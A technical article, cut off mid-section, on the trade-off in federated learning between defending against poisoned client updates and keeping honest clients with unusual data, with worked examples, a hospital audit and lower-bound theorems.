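# Balancing defence against poisoning with inclusion of diverse clients in federated learning

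## Federated learning, poisoning and clients with unusual data

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the clients that hold them, such as phones, banks and hospitals. A server sends the clients the current model, each client trains it further on its own records, and the server merges the results into a new shared model. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) proposed the method for phones, which hold messages and photographs that make good training data but are often too private to collect. Institutions later adopted it in much smaller groups, which *FLamby* (Cyffers, Grimberg and colleagues, 2022) put at 2 to 50 clients.

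The server never sees the clients' data, so a client can send it a harmful update. Defences usually look for updates that differ from the rest and discard them. But honest clients with unusual data also send such updates, so the same defence can exclude a hospital with unusual patients as well as a saboteur. McMahan and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They listed corrupted updates among the practical issues that a deployed system must handle, but left them outside the scope of their paper.

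### One round of federated averaging

The standard algorithm is federated averaging, or FedAvg. Training runs in rounds, and a round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters θₜ₋₁, the numbers that fix what the model outputs, to the clients. In a phone federation it picks a random fraction of them each round; a handful of hospitals can all take part every time.
2. Each client u trains the model on its own nᵤ examples. It computes the gradient of the loss, meaning the direction in which a change of parameters would make the model's errors grow fastest, and takes a small step the opposite way. It repeats this for one or more passes through its data.
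3. The client subtracts the parameters it received from the ones it now has, and sends the difference Δᵤ to the server. This difference is the client's update.
4. The server takes a weighted sum of the updates and adds it to the old parameters:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + η · Σᵤ αᵤ Δᵤ

The factor η sets how far the server moves in one round, and αᵤ is the weight of client u. *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning on non-i.i.d. data* (Khandpur Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer, 2023) gives two possible weights for each of the m clients, either 1/m or nᵤ/n, the client's share of all n training examples. If the server judges a client malicious, it can also set αᵤ to 0. The client may still receive the model but no longer influences it.

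The heart-disease data in FLamby, a collection of medical datasets for testing federated learning, cover 740 patients: 303 in Cleveland, 261 in Hungary, 130 at a US Veterans Affairs (VA) hospital and 46 in Switzerland. The task is to predict heart disease from 13 items of patient information. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026) gives the four sites' shares of the training records, in the same order, as 40.9%, 35.4%, 17.5% and 6.2%. The Swiss update therefore counts for about a sixteenth of the total if updates are weighted by number of records, and a quarter if they are weighted equally. If its weight is 0, the model learns nothing from the Swiss patients.

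### Clients whose data differ

Much of the theory of distributed training assumes that data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), as if someone had shuffled all the records and dealt them out to the clients. Every client's update would then be a noisy estimate of the same underlying update, and one far from the others would be good evidence that something was wrong.

Patients are not distributed randomly among hospitals. The review *Federated Learning in Public Health* lists differences in age, other illnesses, treatment protocols, record systems and diagnostic criteria. For eye clinics, *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence* adds differences in cameras and referral thresholds, so one clinic may see a disease earlier than another. Differences in diagnostic criteria are particularly awkward because two hospitals that define a disease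 differently can honestly give the same patient opposite labels. Data that differ between clients in any of these ways are non-i.i.d.

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2020), in *FedPD*, gave a measure of how far a federation is from the i.i.d. case. Write ∇fᵤ(θ) for the gradient that client u computes on its own data at parameters θ, and ∇f(θ) for the gradient of the global objective, the average over all clients. The data are δ-non-i.i.d. if

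‖∇fᵤ(θ) − ∇f(θ)‖ ≤ δ for every client u and all θ.

At δ = 0 all clients pull the model in exactly the same direction, and δ can grow without limit.

For example, suppose the model is a single number θ that estimates patients' blood pressure, and each hospital's loss is half the squared distance between θ and its own patients' average. That average is 130 at three hospitals and 150 at the fourth. The gradients are θ − 130 (three times) and θ − 150, and their mean is θ − 135. The three similar hospitals' gradients are 5 away from the mean and the fourth's is 15 away, so the smallest δ that covers all four is 15, which is determined by the fourth hospital alone.

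With equal weights, training settles at θ = 135. In every further round, the three similar hospitals still send updates that would lower θ, while the fourth sends one that would raise it and is three times as large as any of theirs. Nothing is wrong with the fourth hospital, and more training will not make its updates match the others.

In real systems, clients' updates can differ more than their gradients do. To save communication, clients often make several passes through their data before sending an update, and during those passes each local model moves towards the solution that suits its own data. *FedHST* describes this effect, which researchers call client drift.

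Most experiments imitate such differences by splitting one standard dataset so that each client gets a skewed mix of labels. Cyffers and colleagues warn that these artificial splits may miss the complexity of real differences between sites. The warning is especially relevant to research on fairness. In *Fairness in Federated Learning*, Taik, Chehbouni and Farnadi (2025) reviewed 121 papers on fairness and bias and found that fewer than 10% tested their methods on data from the intended field of use.

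### Poisoning

Poisoning a model means damaging or steering it by training on altered data or sending altered updates. *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) divides attacks into untargeted ones, which make the model worse in general, and targeted ones, which make it fail only on inputs the attacker chooses.

The simplest poisoning technique is label flipping. For example, a malicious hospital marks some of its sick patients as healthy, then follows the training protocol exactly. The hospital needs access to its own labels but no knowledge of the model. However, the server averages the poisoned update with updates from honest clients, which dilutes it. Nguyen and colleagues cite work in which flipped labels had little effect for this reason.

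An attacker who alters the update itself has more freedom. In the heart data, a malicious Swiss hospital with a weight of 6.2% could multiply its update by about 16 to cancel the dilution, though an update of that size is easy to notice. Malkani also tests reversing the update's sign, sending pure random noise, and sending a vector placed inside the natural spread of the honest updates so that it does not stand out. Broken equipment and mistaken label codes can do similar damage without malice. A "Byzantine client" is one that may send anything for any reason, malicious or not.

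Backdoors are targeted attacks with a hidden trigger. Ozdayi and Kantarcioglu (2021), in *The Impact of Data Distribution on Fairness and Robustness in Federated Learning*, give the example of a model that classifies pictures as cars or planes. The attacker puts a certain logo on some pictures of blue cars and labels those pictures "plane". The trained model then classifies blue cars with the logo as planes but still classifies ordinary blue cars correctly, so testing it on clean pictures doesn't reveal the backdoor.

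Their experiment had ten clients, one of them malicious, and no defence. On small pictures of clothing, the backdoor worked on 64% of test images when the clients' data differed moderately and on 77% when they differed more. Overall accuracy fell only from 89.9% to 88.5%. On a second set of pictures, the backdoor worked about 90% of the time with moderate differences, and greater differences barely changed that. These are early results on toy data, but they suggest that diverse clients can make a federation easier to attack, even apart from the difficulty of filtering out dishonest clients.

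Several attackers may also collude, or one person may register many fake clients, which is known as a Sybil attack. If 50 fake phones join 100 real ones and every client has equal weight, the fake phones hold a third of the total. Fake hospitals are much harder to pass off, but in a small federation, taking over a few real sites can be enough. Cleveland and Hungary together hold 76% of the heart training data, so an intruder who took over both would control most of an average weighted by dataset size. Khandpur Singh and colleagues point out that colluding clients can also shift the centre of the updates, which many defences use as the reference point for judging which clients are unusual.

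### What the server cannot tell

In the example of the four hospitals' blood pressures, suppose the fourth has ordinary patients with an average of 130, but someone there has added 20 to every reading. It then sends exactly the update that an honest hospital with an average of 150 would send, and the server has no way to distinguish the two hospitals from that number.

Inspecting clients' records would show whether an unusual update came from an attacker or from an honest client with unusual data, but clients joined on the understanding that nobody would see those records. Defences must therefore rely on indirect signs, which attackers can manipulate. *Fairis* (2026) describes poisoning that makes a model unfair while barely changing its accuracy, so that the malicious update lies within the normal range of honest ones. Honest updates can also look extreme, because some training schemes deliberately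 enlarge the updates of clients the model serves badly. In such schemes, according to *FUSE* (2026), size alone cannot distinguish an honest client from an attacker who has scaled up an update.

The server can therefore err by rejecting an honest update (a false alarm) or accepting a malicious one (a missed attack). A stricter filter generally misses fewer attacks but rejects more honest updates. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* describes a dilemma between training with a robust method, which may itself make the model unfair, and training without one, which lets attackers make it unfair.

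False alarms are easy to underrate because the model's average performance may still look fine. Taik and colleagues point out that a wrongly flagged client can lose its reputation, its place in later projects, and any payment that depends on taking part. They want designers to ask explicitly whether excluding a legitimate client would do more harm than missing an attacker. The answer surely varies. A backdoor in a diagnostic model could hurt patients wherever it is used, while excluding one clinic mostly harms people like its own patients.

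### Three meanings of "fair"

Papers on this subject use "fair" for at least three different properties, and a method can deliver one without the others.

Acceptance fairness concerns the server's decisions about clients. It holds when honest clients of every group have their updates accepted equally often, or, put as false alarms:

P(rejected | honest, minority) = P(rejected | honest, majority).

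Khandpur Singh and colleagues take this condition from the literature on fair classification, where it is called equal opportunity. They count acceptance as the positive outcome, so a false alarm here is a false negative in their terms. The condition requires only that the false-alarm rate be the same in both groups, so a filter that rejects half of the honest clients in each group satisfies it.

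Client performance fairness is about how well the finished model works for each client. Taik and colleagues report that most papers measure it by the variance of accuracy across clients, and that some look only at the worst-served client. Group fairness requires the model's errors to fall equally on groups of people, such as women and men, whose members may be spread over many clients.

The heart data show the first property without the second. Malkani repeated the published FedAvg baseline on the four hospitals without a filter, so the server accepted every update and acceptance fairness held trivially. But the shared model was right for about 73% of test patients in Cleveland and 72% in Hungary, against 64% at the VA hospital and 65% in Switzerland. (The Swiss figure rests on 16 test patients and varied widely between runs.) The reverse can happen when a server rejects an honest client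 but the model still works well for it because other clients have similar data.

A model can perform equally well for every client and still perform unequally across groups of people. Suppose two banks train a fraud detector together, a setting Taik and colleagues discuss. Each bank has 900 customers from a majority group and 100 from a minority, and the model misjudges 36 of the 900 and 14 of the 100. Both banks have an error rate of 5%, so client performance fairness is perfect, but within each bank the rate is 4% for the majority and 14% for the minority.

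### Inclusion as a design goal

Robust aggregation combines clients' updates by a rule that stops a limited number of bad updates from moving the result far. Work on it mostly aimed to keep attackers out and the model accurate. In the conference paper *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning* (2020), Khandpur Singh, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues added an explicit second aim, to keep diverse clients in while still catching poisoners. The 2023 journal article extended the work to non-i.i.d. data and gave two reasons for this aim. It is unjust for honest participants to suffer because their data are different, and a model that ignores minorities learns less than it could from the data.

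The first reason holds regardless of accuracy, but the second depends on whose accuracy counts. If the server in the blood-pressure example drops the fourth hospital, the model settles at 130 instead of 135. The average squared error over all four hospitals rises from 75 to 100, even though the model becomes more accurate for the other three. Testing only on majority data would therefore make the exclusion look like an improvement.

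Excluding a large client clearly reduces accuracy. Under several of the robust rules that Malkani tested on the heart data, losing Cleveland's honest contribution lowered accuracy by 15.0 to 19.1 percentage points. Excluding a small minority client will seldom change average accuracy that much, so the case for including it rests more on justice and on the people it serves.

Khandpur Singh and colleagues studied only label flipping and left other attacks for future work. They look for similarities among unusual updates, or among the clients that send them. They reason that members of a real minority should resemble one another, while an attacker is more likely to stand alone.

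## How outlier filters reject honest minority clients

Khandpur Singh and colleagues set out to improve a simple defence in which the server averages all the updates, measures how far each one lies from that average, and discards those that lie unusually far away. Other forms of robust aggregation leave extreme updates with little or no effect, without labelling any client malicious. An honest client with unusual data can lose its influence under any of these methods.

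### A cut-off based on quartiles

Let dᵤ be the distance between client u's update and the average update. The server sorts these distances and finds the first quartile Q₁, which a quarter of them fall below, and the third quartile Q₃, which three quarters fall below. The difference Q₃ − Q₁ is the interquartile range, or IQR. The server keeps an update if

Q₁ − 1.5 · IQR ≤ dᵤ ≤ Q₃ + 1.5 · IQR

and otherwise gives the client a weight of 0. The lower limit seldom matters, because it is often below zero.

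Suppose each update is a single number. Eight majority clients send 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2, one minority client sends 3.0, and an attacker sends 3.2. The average is 1.42. The majority's updates are between 0.22 and 0.62 from the average, while the minority client's is 1.58 away and the attacker's is 1.78 away. The quartiles of the ten distances are 0.345 and 0.595, so the interquartile range is 0.25, and the server rejects any update farther from the average than 0.595 + 1.5 × 0.25 = 0.97. It therefore rejects both the minority client's update and the attacker's, and moves the model by the majority's average of 1.0, although the average of all nine honest clients is 1.22.

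Suppose instead that there are three minority clients, sending 2.9, 3.0 and 3.1. The average rises to 1.68 and the cut-off to about 2.12. The attacker is now 1.52 from the average, so the server accepts every update, including the attacker's. The client at 3.0 sent the same update in both cases, but the server rejected it when it was the only minority client and accepted it when two others sent similar updates.

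The cut-off jumps because four of the twelve clients are now unusual. That is more than a quarter, so Q₃ falls among the unusual distances and widens the IQR. One extra minority client, at 2.9, would have been enough for the server to accept every update. With three minority clients, the attacker could raise its distance to 3.68 before the server rejected its update. An attacker could also get the same cut-off by submitting the updates at 2.9 and 3.1 from fake clients.

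Khandpur Singh and colleagues note that a server can guard against collusion by measuring distances from a median instead of an average. In this example, using the median lowers the cut-off to 0.49 with one minority client and raises it to 4.41 with three, which would let the attacker send anything up to 5.5.

The filter also works poorly when there are few clients. In the blood-pressure example, the four hospitals lie 5, 5, 5 and 15 from the mean and the cut-off is 11.25, so the server drops the fourth hospital in every round.

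### Median and trimmed mean

The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value of the clients' updates separately for each model parameter. In the example with one minority client and one attacker, the two middle values are 1.0 and 1.1, so the result is 1.05. It would still be 1.05 if the minority client had sent 1.3 or 300, because only the side of the middle on which an update lies matters. This stops an attacker from dragging the model away, but it also prevents an honest client from conveying how different its patients are.

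In a model with many parameters, the median can remove what only a minority of clients can teach it. Suppose three of ten hospitals treat children, and one parameter matters only for children. The three hospitals send 1 for that parameter and the other seven send 0. The average is 0.3, but the median is 0 in every round, so the model never learns that parameter.

The trimmed mean is a compromise. The server chooses a number f of attackers to guard against, drops the f largest and f smallest values of each parameter, and averages the rest. For the children's parameter, the result is 0.17 if f is 2 and 0 if f is 3. In the ten-client example with f = 1, the server drops 0.8 and the attacker's 3.2, keeps the minority client's 3.0, and gets 1.28, close to the honest average of 1.22. But if the attacker leaves, the minority client's value becomes the largest, so the server drops it and the result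 falls to 1.03.

*Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) reports the same difficulty in a task without model training. Several auditors each estimate the gap between two groups' rates of positive outcomes, and a robust rule combines their estimates. Even without attackers, the honest estimates were so widely spread that their median differed from the true overall gap. Heavier trimming brought the trimmed mean closer to the median and, in one test, raised the share of false "fair" verdicts from 20% to 35%.

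### Krum and the geometric median

Krum selects an update that has many close neighbours. With n clients, the server scores each update by summing its squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours, then adopts the update with the lowest score. In the ten-client example with f = 1, each score covers seven neighbours. Krum adopts an update of 1.0, which scores 0.12. The minority client's update scores 22.9 because only the attacker's update is nearby and the other six neighbours counted are from majority clients.

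Krum keeps only one client's update, so it discards most of the majority's updates too. Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates, usually n − f of them. In the example, it drops only the attacker's update and returns the honest average, 1.22, because the attacker's update is the most extreme. If the attacker sent 2.5, Multi-Krum would keep that update and drop the minority client's.

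Krum has another weakness when honest clients form separate groups. According to *SpectralKrum* (2025), it may then switch between the groups from round to round, or select an attacker placed in the middle of them. Suppose five honest clients send 1, five send 3, and an attacker sends 2. With f = 1, Krum scores each client by adding up the squared distances to its eight nearest neighbours, and selects the client with the lowest score. An honest client scores 13, because four neighbours are at squared distance 0, the attacker is at 1 and three clients are at 4. The attacker has eight neighbours at squared distance 1, so it scores 8 and is selected. This does no harm if the model has only that parameter, because 2 is the honest average. But if there is a second parameter, for which every honest client sends 0, the attacker can send up to about 0.84 for it and still have the lowest score.

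The geometric median is the point z that minimises the sum of the distances to all the updates, Σᵤ ‖z − Δᵤ‖. It is a weighted average of the updates in which each client's weight is proportional to 1/‖z − Δᵤ‖, so a client five times as far from z as another gets a fifth of the weight and pulls on z equally hard. For single numbers, the geometric median equals the ordinary median. In more dimensions, a distant client keeps some influence, but if honest clients form several groups, z can land on a compromise that suits none of them, as *SpectralKrum* points out.

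The table shows what each rule returns in the one-number example when the server guards against one attacker.

| Rule | One minority client, no attacker | One minority client, one attacker | Three minority clients, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of honest updates (the target) | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.55 |
| Average of all updates | 1.22 | 1.42 | 1.68 |
| Quartile filter | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.68 |
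| Median or geometric median | 1.00 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Trimmed mean | 1.03 | 1.28 | 1.62 |
| Krum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| Multi-Krum | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.55 |

The minority client does worst in the first column, where nobody is attacking. A server set up to reject one update per round still rejects one when there is no attacker, and that update comes from the most unusual honest client. If attacks are rare, this happens in most rounds.

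Mathematical guarantees of robustness don't prevent this. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) calls a rule (f, κ)-robust if, whichever n − f clients are the honest ones,

‖result − honest average‖² ≤ κ · (variance of the honest updates).

For a slightly modified Krum, it proves that this holds with κ = 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). With ten clients and one attacker, κ is 6.75. The nine honest updates in the example have a variance of 0.41, so the result may be up to 1.66 away from the honest average. Krum's output of 1.0 is only 0.22 away, so it satisfies the guarantee even though it ignores the minority client. Without that client, the variance would be 0.015 and the permitted error 0.32. Unusual honest clients therefore loosen the guarantee, which does not protect any one of them. Practitioners often preferred Multi-Krum to Krum because it performed better, but it had no guarantee of this kind until Bareilles,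 Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) proved one in *Byzantine Machine Learning*.

### Tests without attackers

When the data are i.i.d., these rules work as intended and reduce accuracy only slightly when there is no attack. *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair* tested them on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, shared among ten clients. One malicious client tried to make the model accurate on two classes and inaccurate on the others. Without a defence, accuracy fell from 92.7% to 17.9%. With Krum or the trimmed mean, it fell only to about 63%. Without an attack, the two defences lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

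The harm is greater when clients hold different mixes of classes. *BOBA* (2022) compared the rules in that setting, again without attackers, and measured each class's recall, the share of its examples that the model classifies correctly. Models trained with the median or Krum failed completely on some classes. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum, which use more of the clients, did better, but Multi-Krum still lost noticeable recall on some classes even when its overall accuracy was good. The geometric median reduced the bias because it gives every update a positive weight, but it was easier to attack than Multi-Krum. Bucketing, which averages clients' updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule, also reduced the bias but weakened the defence.

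Clients often represent people, so excluding clients can also make a model less fair across demographic groups. Touat and Bouchenak studied this in *Towards Robust and Bias-free Federated Learning* (2023). Malkani cites their paper for demographic unfairness under robust aggregation on standard tabular datasets of personal records, and Taik and colleagues cite it for the risk that a server mistakes underrepresented clients for attackers.

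A broader comparison, *On the Hidden Costs of Fairness in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025), tested six robust methods on three image datasets. Its clients exchanged updates directly with one another instead of through a server. Even without an attack, all six methods made the model less fair between groups than weighted averaging did, and subtle attacks made the gap worse. The damage varied by method, but the paper attributes it in every case to treating statistical deviation as a sign of attack.

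### An audit of real hospitals

Most tests of these rules use 20 to 100 artificial clients of equal size. Malkani's audit, from November 2026, used three medical datasets from FLamby with their real divisions between institutions. The datasets contain heart-disease data from four hospitals, survival data on breast-cancer patients from six regions, and pictures of skin lesions from six centres. The audit compared eight rules in 54,214 training runs: plain federated averaging, the median, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median, Bulyan (Krum followed by trimming) and centred clipping, which shortens long updates instead of discarding them.

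Several rules could not be used because there were too few clients. Krum and Multi-Krum need at least 2f + 3 clients to guard against f attackers, which means five for one attacker, and the heart federation has four. Bulyan needs seven for one attacker, which ruled it out in every federation. The trimmed mean still works with four hospitals, but after removing the highest and lowest values it averages the middle two, which is the median.

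Malkani first ran the rules with every hospital honest and the server set to guard against one attacker. For each hospital, the audit computed a relative influence, which is its actual share in the combined update divided by its share under plain averaging. A value of 1 means the rule did not change the hospital's influence, and 0.5 means the rule halved it. The next table gives the results with all hospitals weighted equally. Each cell lists the average performance in percent, the performance of the worst-served hospital, and the name and relative influence of the hospital with the least influence.

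| Rule, equal weights | Heart disease | Breast cancer | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 70.9 / 66.6 | 82.0 / 64.3 | 49.6 / 43.8 |
| Median | 72.8 / 69.8; Switzerland 0.49 | 79.2 / 65.6; South 0.64 | 44.3 / 37.1; centre 0 0.48 |
| Trimmed mean | same as median | 80.5 / 66.3; South 0.80 | 46.5 / 39.5; centre 0 0.63 |
| Krum | unusable | 69.0 / 51.1; South 0.00 | 23.2 / 17.7; centre 0 0.00 |
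| Multi-Krum | unusable | 81.2 / 63.8; West 0.58 | 48.0 / 36.8; centre 3 0.00 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 / 65.8; Switzerland 0.66 | 79.7 / 64.4; West 0.40 | 44.2 / 37.8; centre 0 0.43 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 / 70.7; Switzerland 0.64 | 81.9 / 64.3; West 0.87 | 49.4 / 43.5; centre 0 0.83 |

The performance measure is ordinary accuracy for heart disease, accuracy averaged over the types of lesion for skin lesions, and, for breast cancer, the share of patient pairs whose order of survival the model predicts correctly. The breast-cancer figures for single regions are uncertain because the test data contain only 32 deaths, four of them in the South.

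The median, trimmed mean, geometric median and clipping all took the most influence from institutions whose updates lay far from the rest. On the heart data, the institution that lost the most was Switzerland, the smallest hospital, with 30 training patients. On the other two datasets, larger institutions tended to send the more distant updates and lost the most influence. Centre 0 supplied 9,930 skin pictures, more than half of the total, but kept less than half of its equal share of influence under the median. The smallest centre, with 351 pictures, gained influence under the median and the geometric median, up to about 1.6 times its share. Under the geometric median, accuracy on that centre's pictures rose from 76.6% to 91.3%, while average accuracy over all the data fell from 49.6% to 44.2%.

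Krum performed much worse than the other rules in these runs. On the breast-cancer data, it chose Canada's update 4.4 times as often as it would have if it had chosen every client equally often, although Canada had only 40 training patients, and performance fell by 13 points. Multi-Krum's average performance was close to that of plain averaging, but it excluded skin centre 3, which had 1,807 images, in every round.

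The heart results complicate the case against robust rules. The median halved Switzerland's influence, but it also raised the average score from 70.9% to 72.8% and the worst-served hospital's score from 66.6% to 69.8%. A plausible reason is that equal weights give a quarter of the total to an update based on 30 patients, which is likely to be noisy. Limiting that update's influence may help everyone, perhaps including the Swiss patients. Clipping did slightly better than the median. These results come from one dataset with four hospitals, but they show that a client can lose influence without its patients being worse served.

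### Weighting by number of records

With plain averaging, weighting clients by their number of records raised average performance on all three datasets, by 3.4 points on the heart data, 0.6 on breast cancer and 5.2 on skin lesions. But on the heart data, it reduced the lowest score at any hospital from 66.6% (Hungary) to 63.0% (the VA hospital).

A weighted median can leave a client with no influence on the result. It sorts the clients' values and adds up their weights from the lowest value upwards, and the result is the value at which the sum reaches half of the total weight. On the heart data, any two of the three larger hospitals hold more than half of the records, so the result is always the middle of those three hospitals' values, wherever the Swiss value falls. Malkani measured the Swiss hospital's influence at 0.00, and the worst-served hospital's accuracy fell to 58.8%.

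Switzerland was too small to have any influence here, even if its update had been perfectly typical. It kept 0.13 of its share under the weighted geometric median and 0.53 under the weighted trimmed mean. The second figure is higher because the trimmed mean decides which values to drop by counting clients and applies the weights only afterwards.

On the skin data, the weights have the opposite effect and let one centre determine the result. Centre 0 holds 53.4% of the training pictures, so the running total of the weights always crosses one half at its value, and the weighted median copies its update. The weighted geometric median does the same, because centre 0 pulls with a force of 0.534 and the other five together can pull back with at most 0.466. The relative influence of those five was between 0.00 and 0.01. Compared with weighted averaging, accuracy fell from 74.3% to 43.1% at centre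 1 and from 48.8% to 33.5% at centre 4. There was no attack, and every client had passed the usual test of having enough participants for the rule.

Malkani recommends choosing which updates to keep by counting clients, then weighting only those that remain. This avoids the dictatorship but doesn't guarantee inclusion. Weighted Multi-Krum follows this order and still gave skin centre 3 no influence.

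### Losing a hospital and being attacked

Malkani then had each institution in turn attack the others. Across attackers and types of attack, plain averaging with equal weights lost an average of 6.6 points on the heart data, 8.8 on breast cancer and 9.4 on skin lesions. The robust rules cut the losses to 1.5–2.9 points on breast cancer and 2.2–5.5 on skin lesions. They hardly helped on the heart data, where the unweighted robust rules ended at 64.1% to 65.0%, compared with 64.3% for plain averaging.

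When a large hospital attacks, the federation also loses the honest update that the hospital would otherwise have sent. Malkani separated the two effects by repeating each run with the hospital absent and everything else the same, down to the order in which the other hospitals used their records (except in the random-noise attack). The total change then splits into two parts:

attacked − clean = (absent − clean) + (attacked − absent).

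The table lists the two parts, first the loss of honest data and then the damage from the attack, in percentage points for the largest institution in each federation.

| Rule | Cleveland (heart disease) | Northeast (breast cancer) | Centre 0 (skin lesions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, equal weights | −8.2 / −7.2 | −3.8 / −18.8 | −10.6 / −8.5 |
| Plain averaging, by records | −1.9 / −15.7 | −3.5 / −25.8 | −15.9 / −17.6 |
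| Median, equal weights | −19.1 / +0.3 | −4.4 / −3.6 | −7.5 / −3.8 |
| Median, by records | −4.5 / −4.3 | −4.7 / −7.9 | −11.4 / −25.1 |
| Geometric median, equal weights | −15.0 / −1.4 | −6.2 / −6.9 | −7.7 / −3.3 |
| Geometric median, by records | −5.3 / −9.0 | −2.5 / −14.5 | −14.6 / −19.5 |
| Multi-Krum, equal weights | unusable | −3.6 / −5.2 | −13.5 / +2.0 |

The first number in each cell also estimates the harm from a false alarm, because a server that wrongly rejects an honest institution loses the same data. With the unweighted median on the heart data, Cleveland's absence accounts for the whole drop, and a malicious Cleveland did no further harm. With plain averaging on the breast-cancer data, most of the drop comes from the attack. Losing the Northeast's data causes a drop of 3.8 points, and letting it attack adds another 18.8.

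Malkani attributes the large heart losses to the missing data, but that can't be the whole explanation, since the record-weighted average lost only 1.9 points without Cleveland. Most of the median's 19.1-point loss probably comes from how it combines the three remaining hospitals.

Multi-Krum's surprising gain of 2.0 points on the skin data follows the same pattern as the one-number example. Multi-Krum drops centre 3 when every centre is honest, but when centre 0 attacks, it drops centre 0 instead and includes centre 3.

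One attack did more harm to the defended model than to the undefended one. The attacker placed its update one standard deviation from the honest average, well inside the normal spread. On the heart data, the worst-served honest hospital lost only 0.3 points under plain averaging with equal weights, but 9.5 under the median and 8.6 under the geometric median. The median depends on the order of the values, so with only four, one well-placed value can change which of them are in the middle.

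The audit also measured how excluding a hospital affects its own patients, by training models without that hospital and testing them on its test data. The largest losses were 34.4 points on the heart data, for Hungary under the weighted trimmed mean, and 42.0 points on the skin data. The exception was the skin federation under the weighted median and geometric median, where centres 1 to 5 lost at most 0.7 points by leaving because centre 0 alone had been determining the model.

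## When an attacker and an unusual honest client look the same

A better filter than those in the previous section might reject fewer honest clients, but no filter can be right in every case if the server has access only to the updates. Two theorems quantify the remaining error.

### Two explanations for the same updates

In the blood-pressure example, the fourth hospital sends the same updates whether its patients really average 150 or someone there adds 20 to every reading. The right model is 135 if the hospital is honest and 130 if it is lying.

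Suppose the server's rule rejects the fourth hospital with probability q. This probability is the same whether the hospital is honest or lying, because the server receives the same numbers in both cases. The false-alarm rate is therefore q and the missed-attack rate is 1 − q. These add up to 1 under any rule, so a stricter rule reduces missed attacks only by increasing false alarms by the same amount. Giving the hospital a smaller weight doesn't solve the problem either, because a model at 132.5 is wrong by 2.5 in both cases, and any other value is further than that from one of the two right answers.

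Attackers can create this ambiguity on purpose. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a "mimic" attack, in which every attacker copies the same honest client's update. Each malicious update is identical to an honest one, but the copied client is counted several times. In a test on images of handwritten digits with 25 clients, five of them attackers, every aggregation rule kept an accuracy of at least 90% when all clients had similar data. When each honest client held only some of the digits, accuracy fell to 37% with Krum, 64% with the median and 79% with the geometric median, while plain averaging still reached 93%. The attackers must know what an honest client is sending, which encrypted connections would normally prevent.

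### How large the error must be

Karimireddy and colleagues turned the two-explanations argument into a theorem. Let n be the number of clients and f the number of attackers. Write Lᵤ(θ) for the loss of client u at parameters θ, L(θ) for the average loss over the honest clients, and L* for the lowest value L can take. The number μ measures how sharply the losses curve upwards around their minimum. G² limits how much the honest clients differ:

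average over honest clients of ‖∇Lᵤ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² for all θ.

Then for any training algorithm, there is a set of clients for which the final parameters θ̂ have an expected error of at least

L(θ̂) − L* ≥ (1/8) · (f/n) · G²/μ and ‖∇L(θ̂)‖² ≥ (1/4) · (f/n) · G².

(The paper prints 1/4 in place of 1/8, but its own construction gives 1/8. The theorem itself fixes only the order of magnitude.)

The proof builds two federations that send the server identical updates:

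1. In one, all n clients are honest. Most have the loss μθ²/2, which is lowest at θ = 0, but f of them have the loss μθ²/2 − aθ, where a = G√(n/f). The average loss is lowest at θ = G√(f/n)/μ.
2. In the other, the f unusual clients are attackers who behave exactly as if they had that second loss. The honest average is now lowest at 0.
3. The algorithm cannot tell the federations apart, so it gives the same answer for both. That answer must be at least half the distance between the two minima away from one of them.

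The blood-pressure example is this construction with θ measured from 130. It has n = 4, f = 1, μ = 1 and a = 20, so G is 10 and the minima are 5 apart. The formulas give lower bounds of 3.125 on the excess loss and 6.25 on the squared gradient, and the compromise of 132.5 attains both. If the fourth hospital's average were 170 instead of 150, the unavoidable loss would be four times as large, and further rounds of training would not reduce it.

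The bound disappears if there are no attackers or if the honest clients do not differ. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025), which uses the same kind of construction, attributes the error to the combination of attackers and differences among honest clients. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) finds a second unavoidable error if the published model must also hide what any single client contributed. This error grows with the number of parameters but shrinks with the square of the number of honest clients, so it can be small in a large federation. The error from attackers depends on their share of clients, so recruiting more clients doesn't reduce it unless that share falls.

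The server also has to guess f, the number of attackers. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* (Chen, Zhang and Huang, 2025) showed that guessing too low can lead to an arbitrarily bad model, while guessing too high can add error even when nobody attacks. If the server guards against g attackers and there are f, the robustness factor κ from the previous section cannot be smaller than g/(n − f − g). With 20 honest clients and no attackers, guarding against two gives a minimum of 0.11, and guarding against eight gives 0.67. Plain averaging would have no error in that case, but the server cannot tell from the updates that there are no attackers.

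### Why fewer than half can be too many

No algorithm can give useful guarantees once half of the clients are malicious. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues proved in *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) that this limit can be lower when clients differ.

They first replaced the condition on G, which fails even for simple regression. Suppose one client's loss is θ²/2 and a second client's data have nothing to do with θ. Their gradients are θ and 0, and each differs from the average by θ/2. The squared difference, θ²/4, grows without limit as θ moves away from 0, so no fixed G² covers it. Allouah and colleagues therefore let the permitted difference grow with the average gradient. Honest clients satisfy (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity if, for all θ,

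average over honest clients of ‖∇Lᵤ(θ) − ∇L(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇L(θ)‖².

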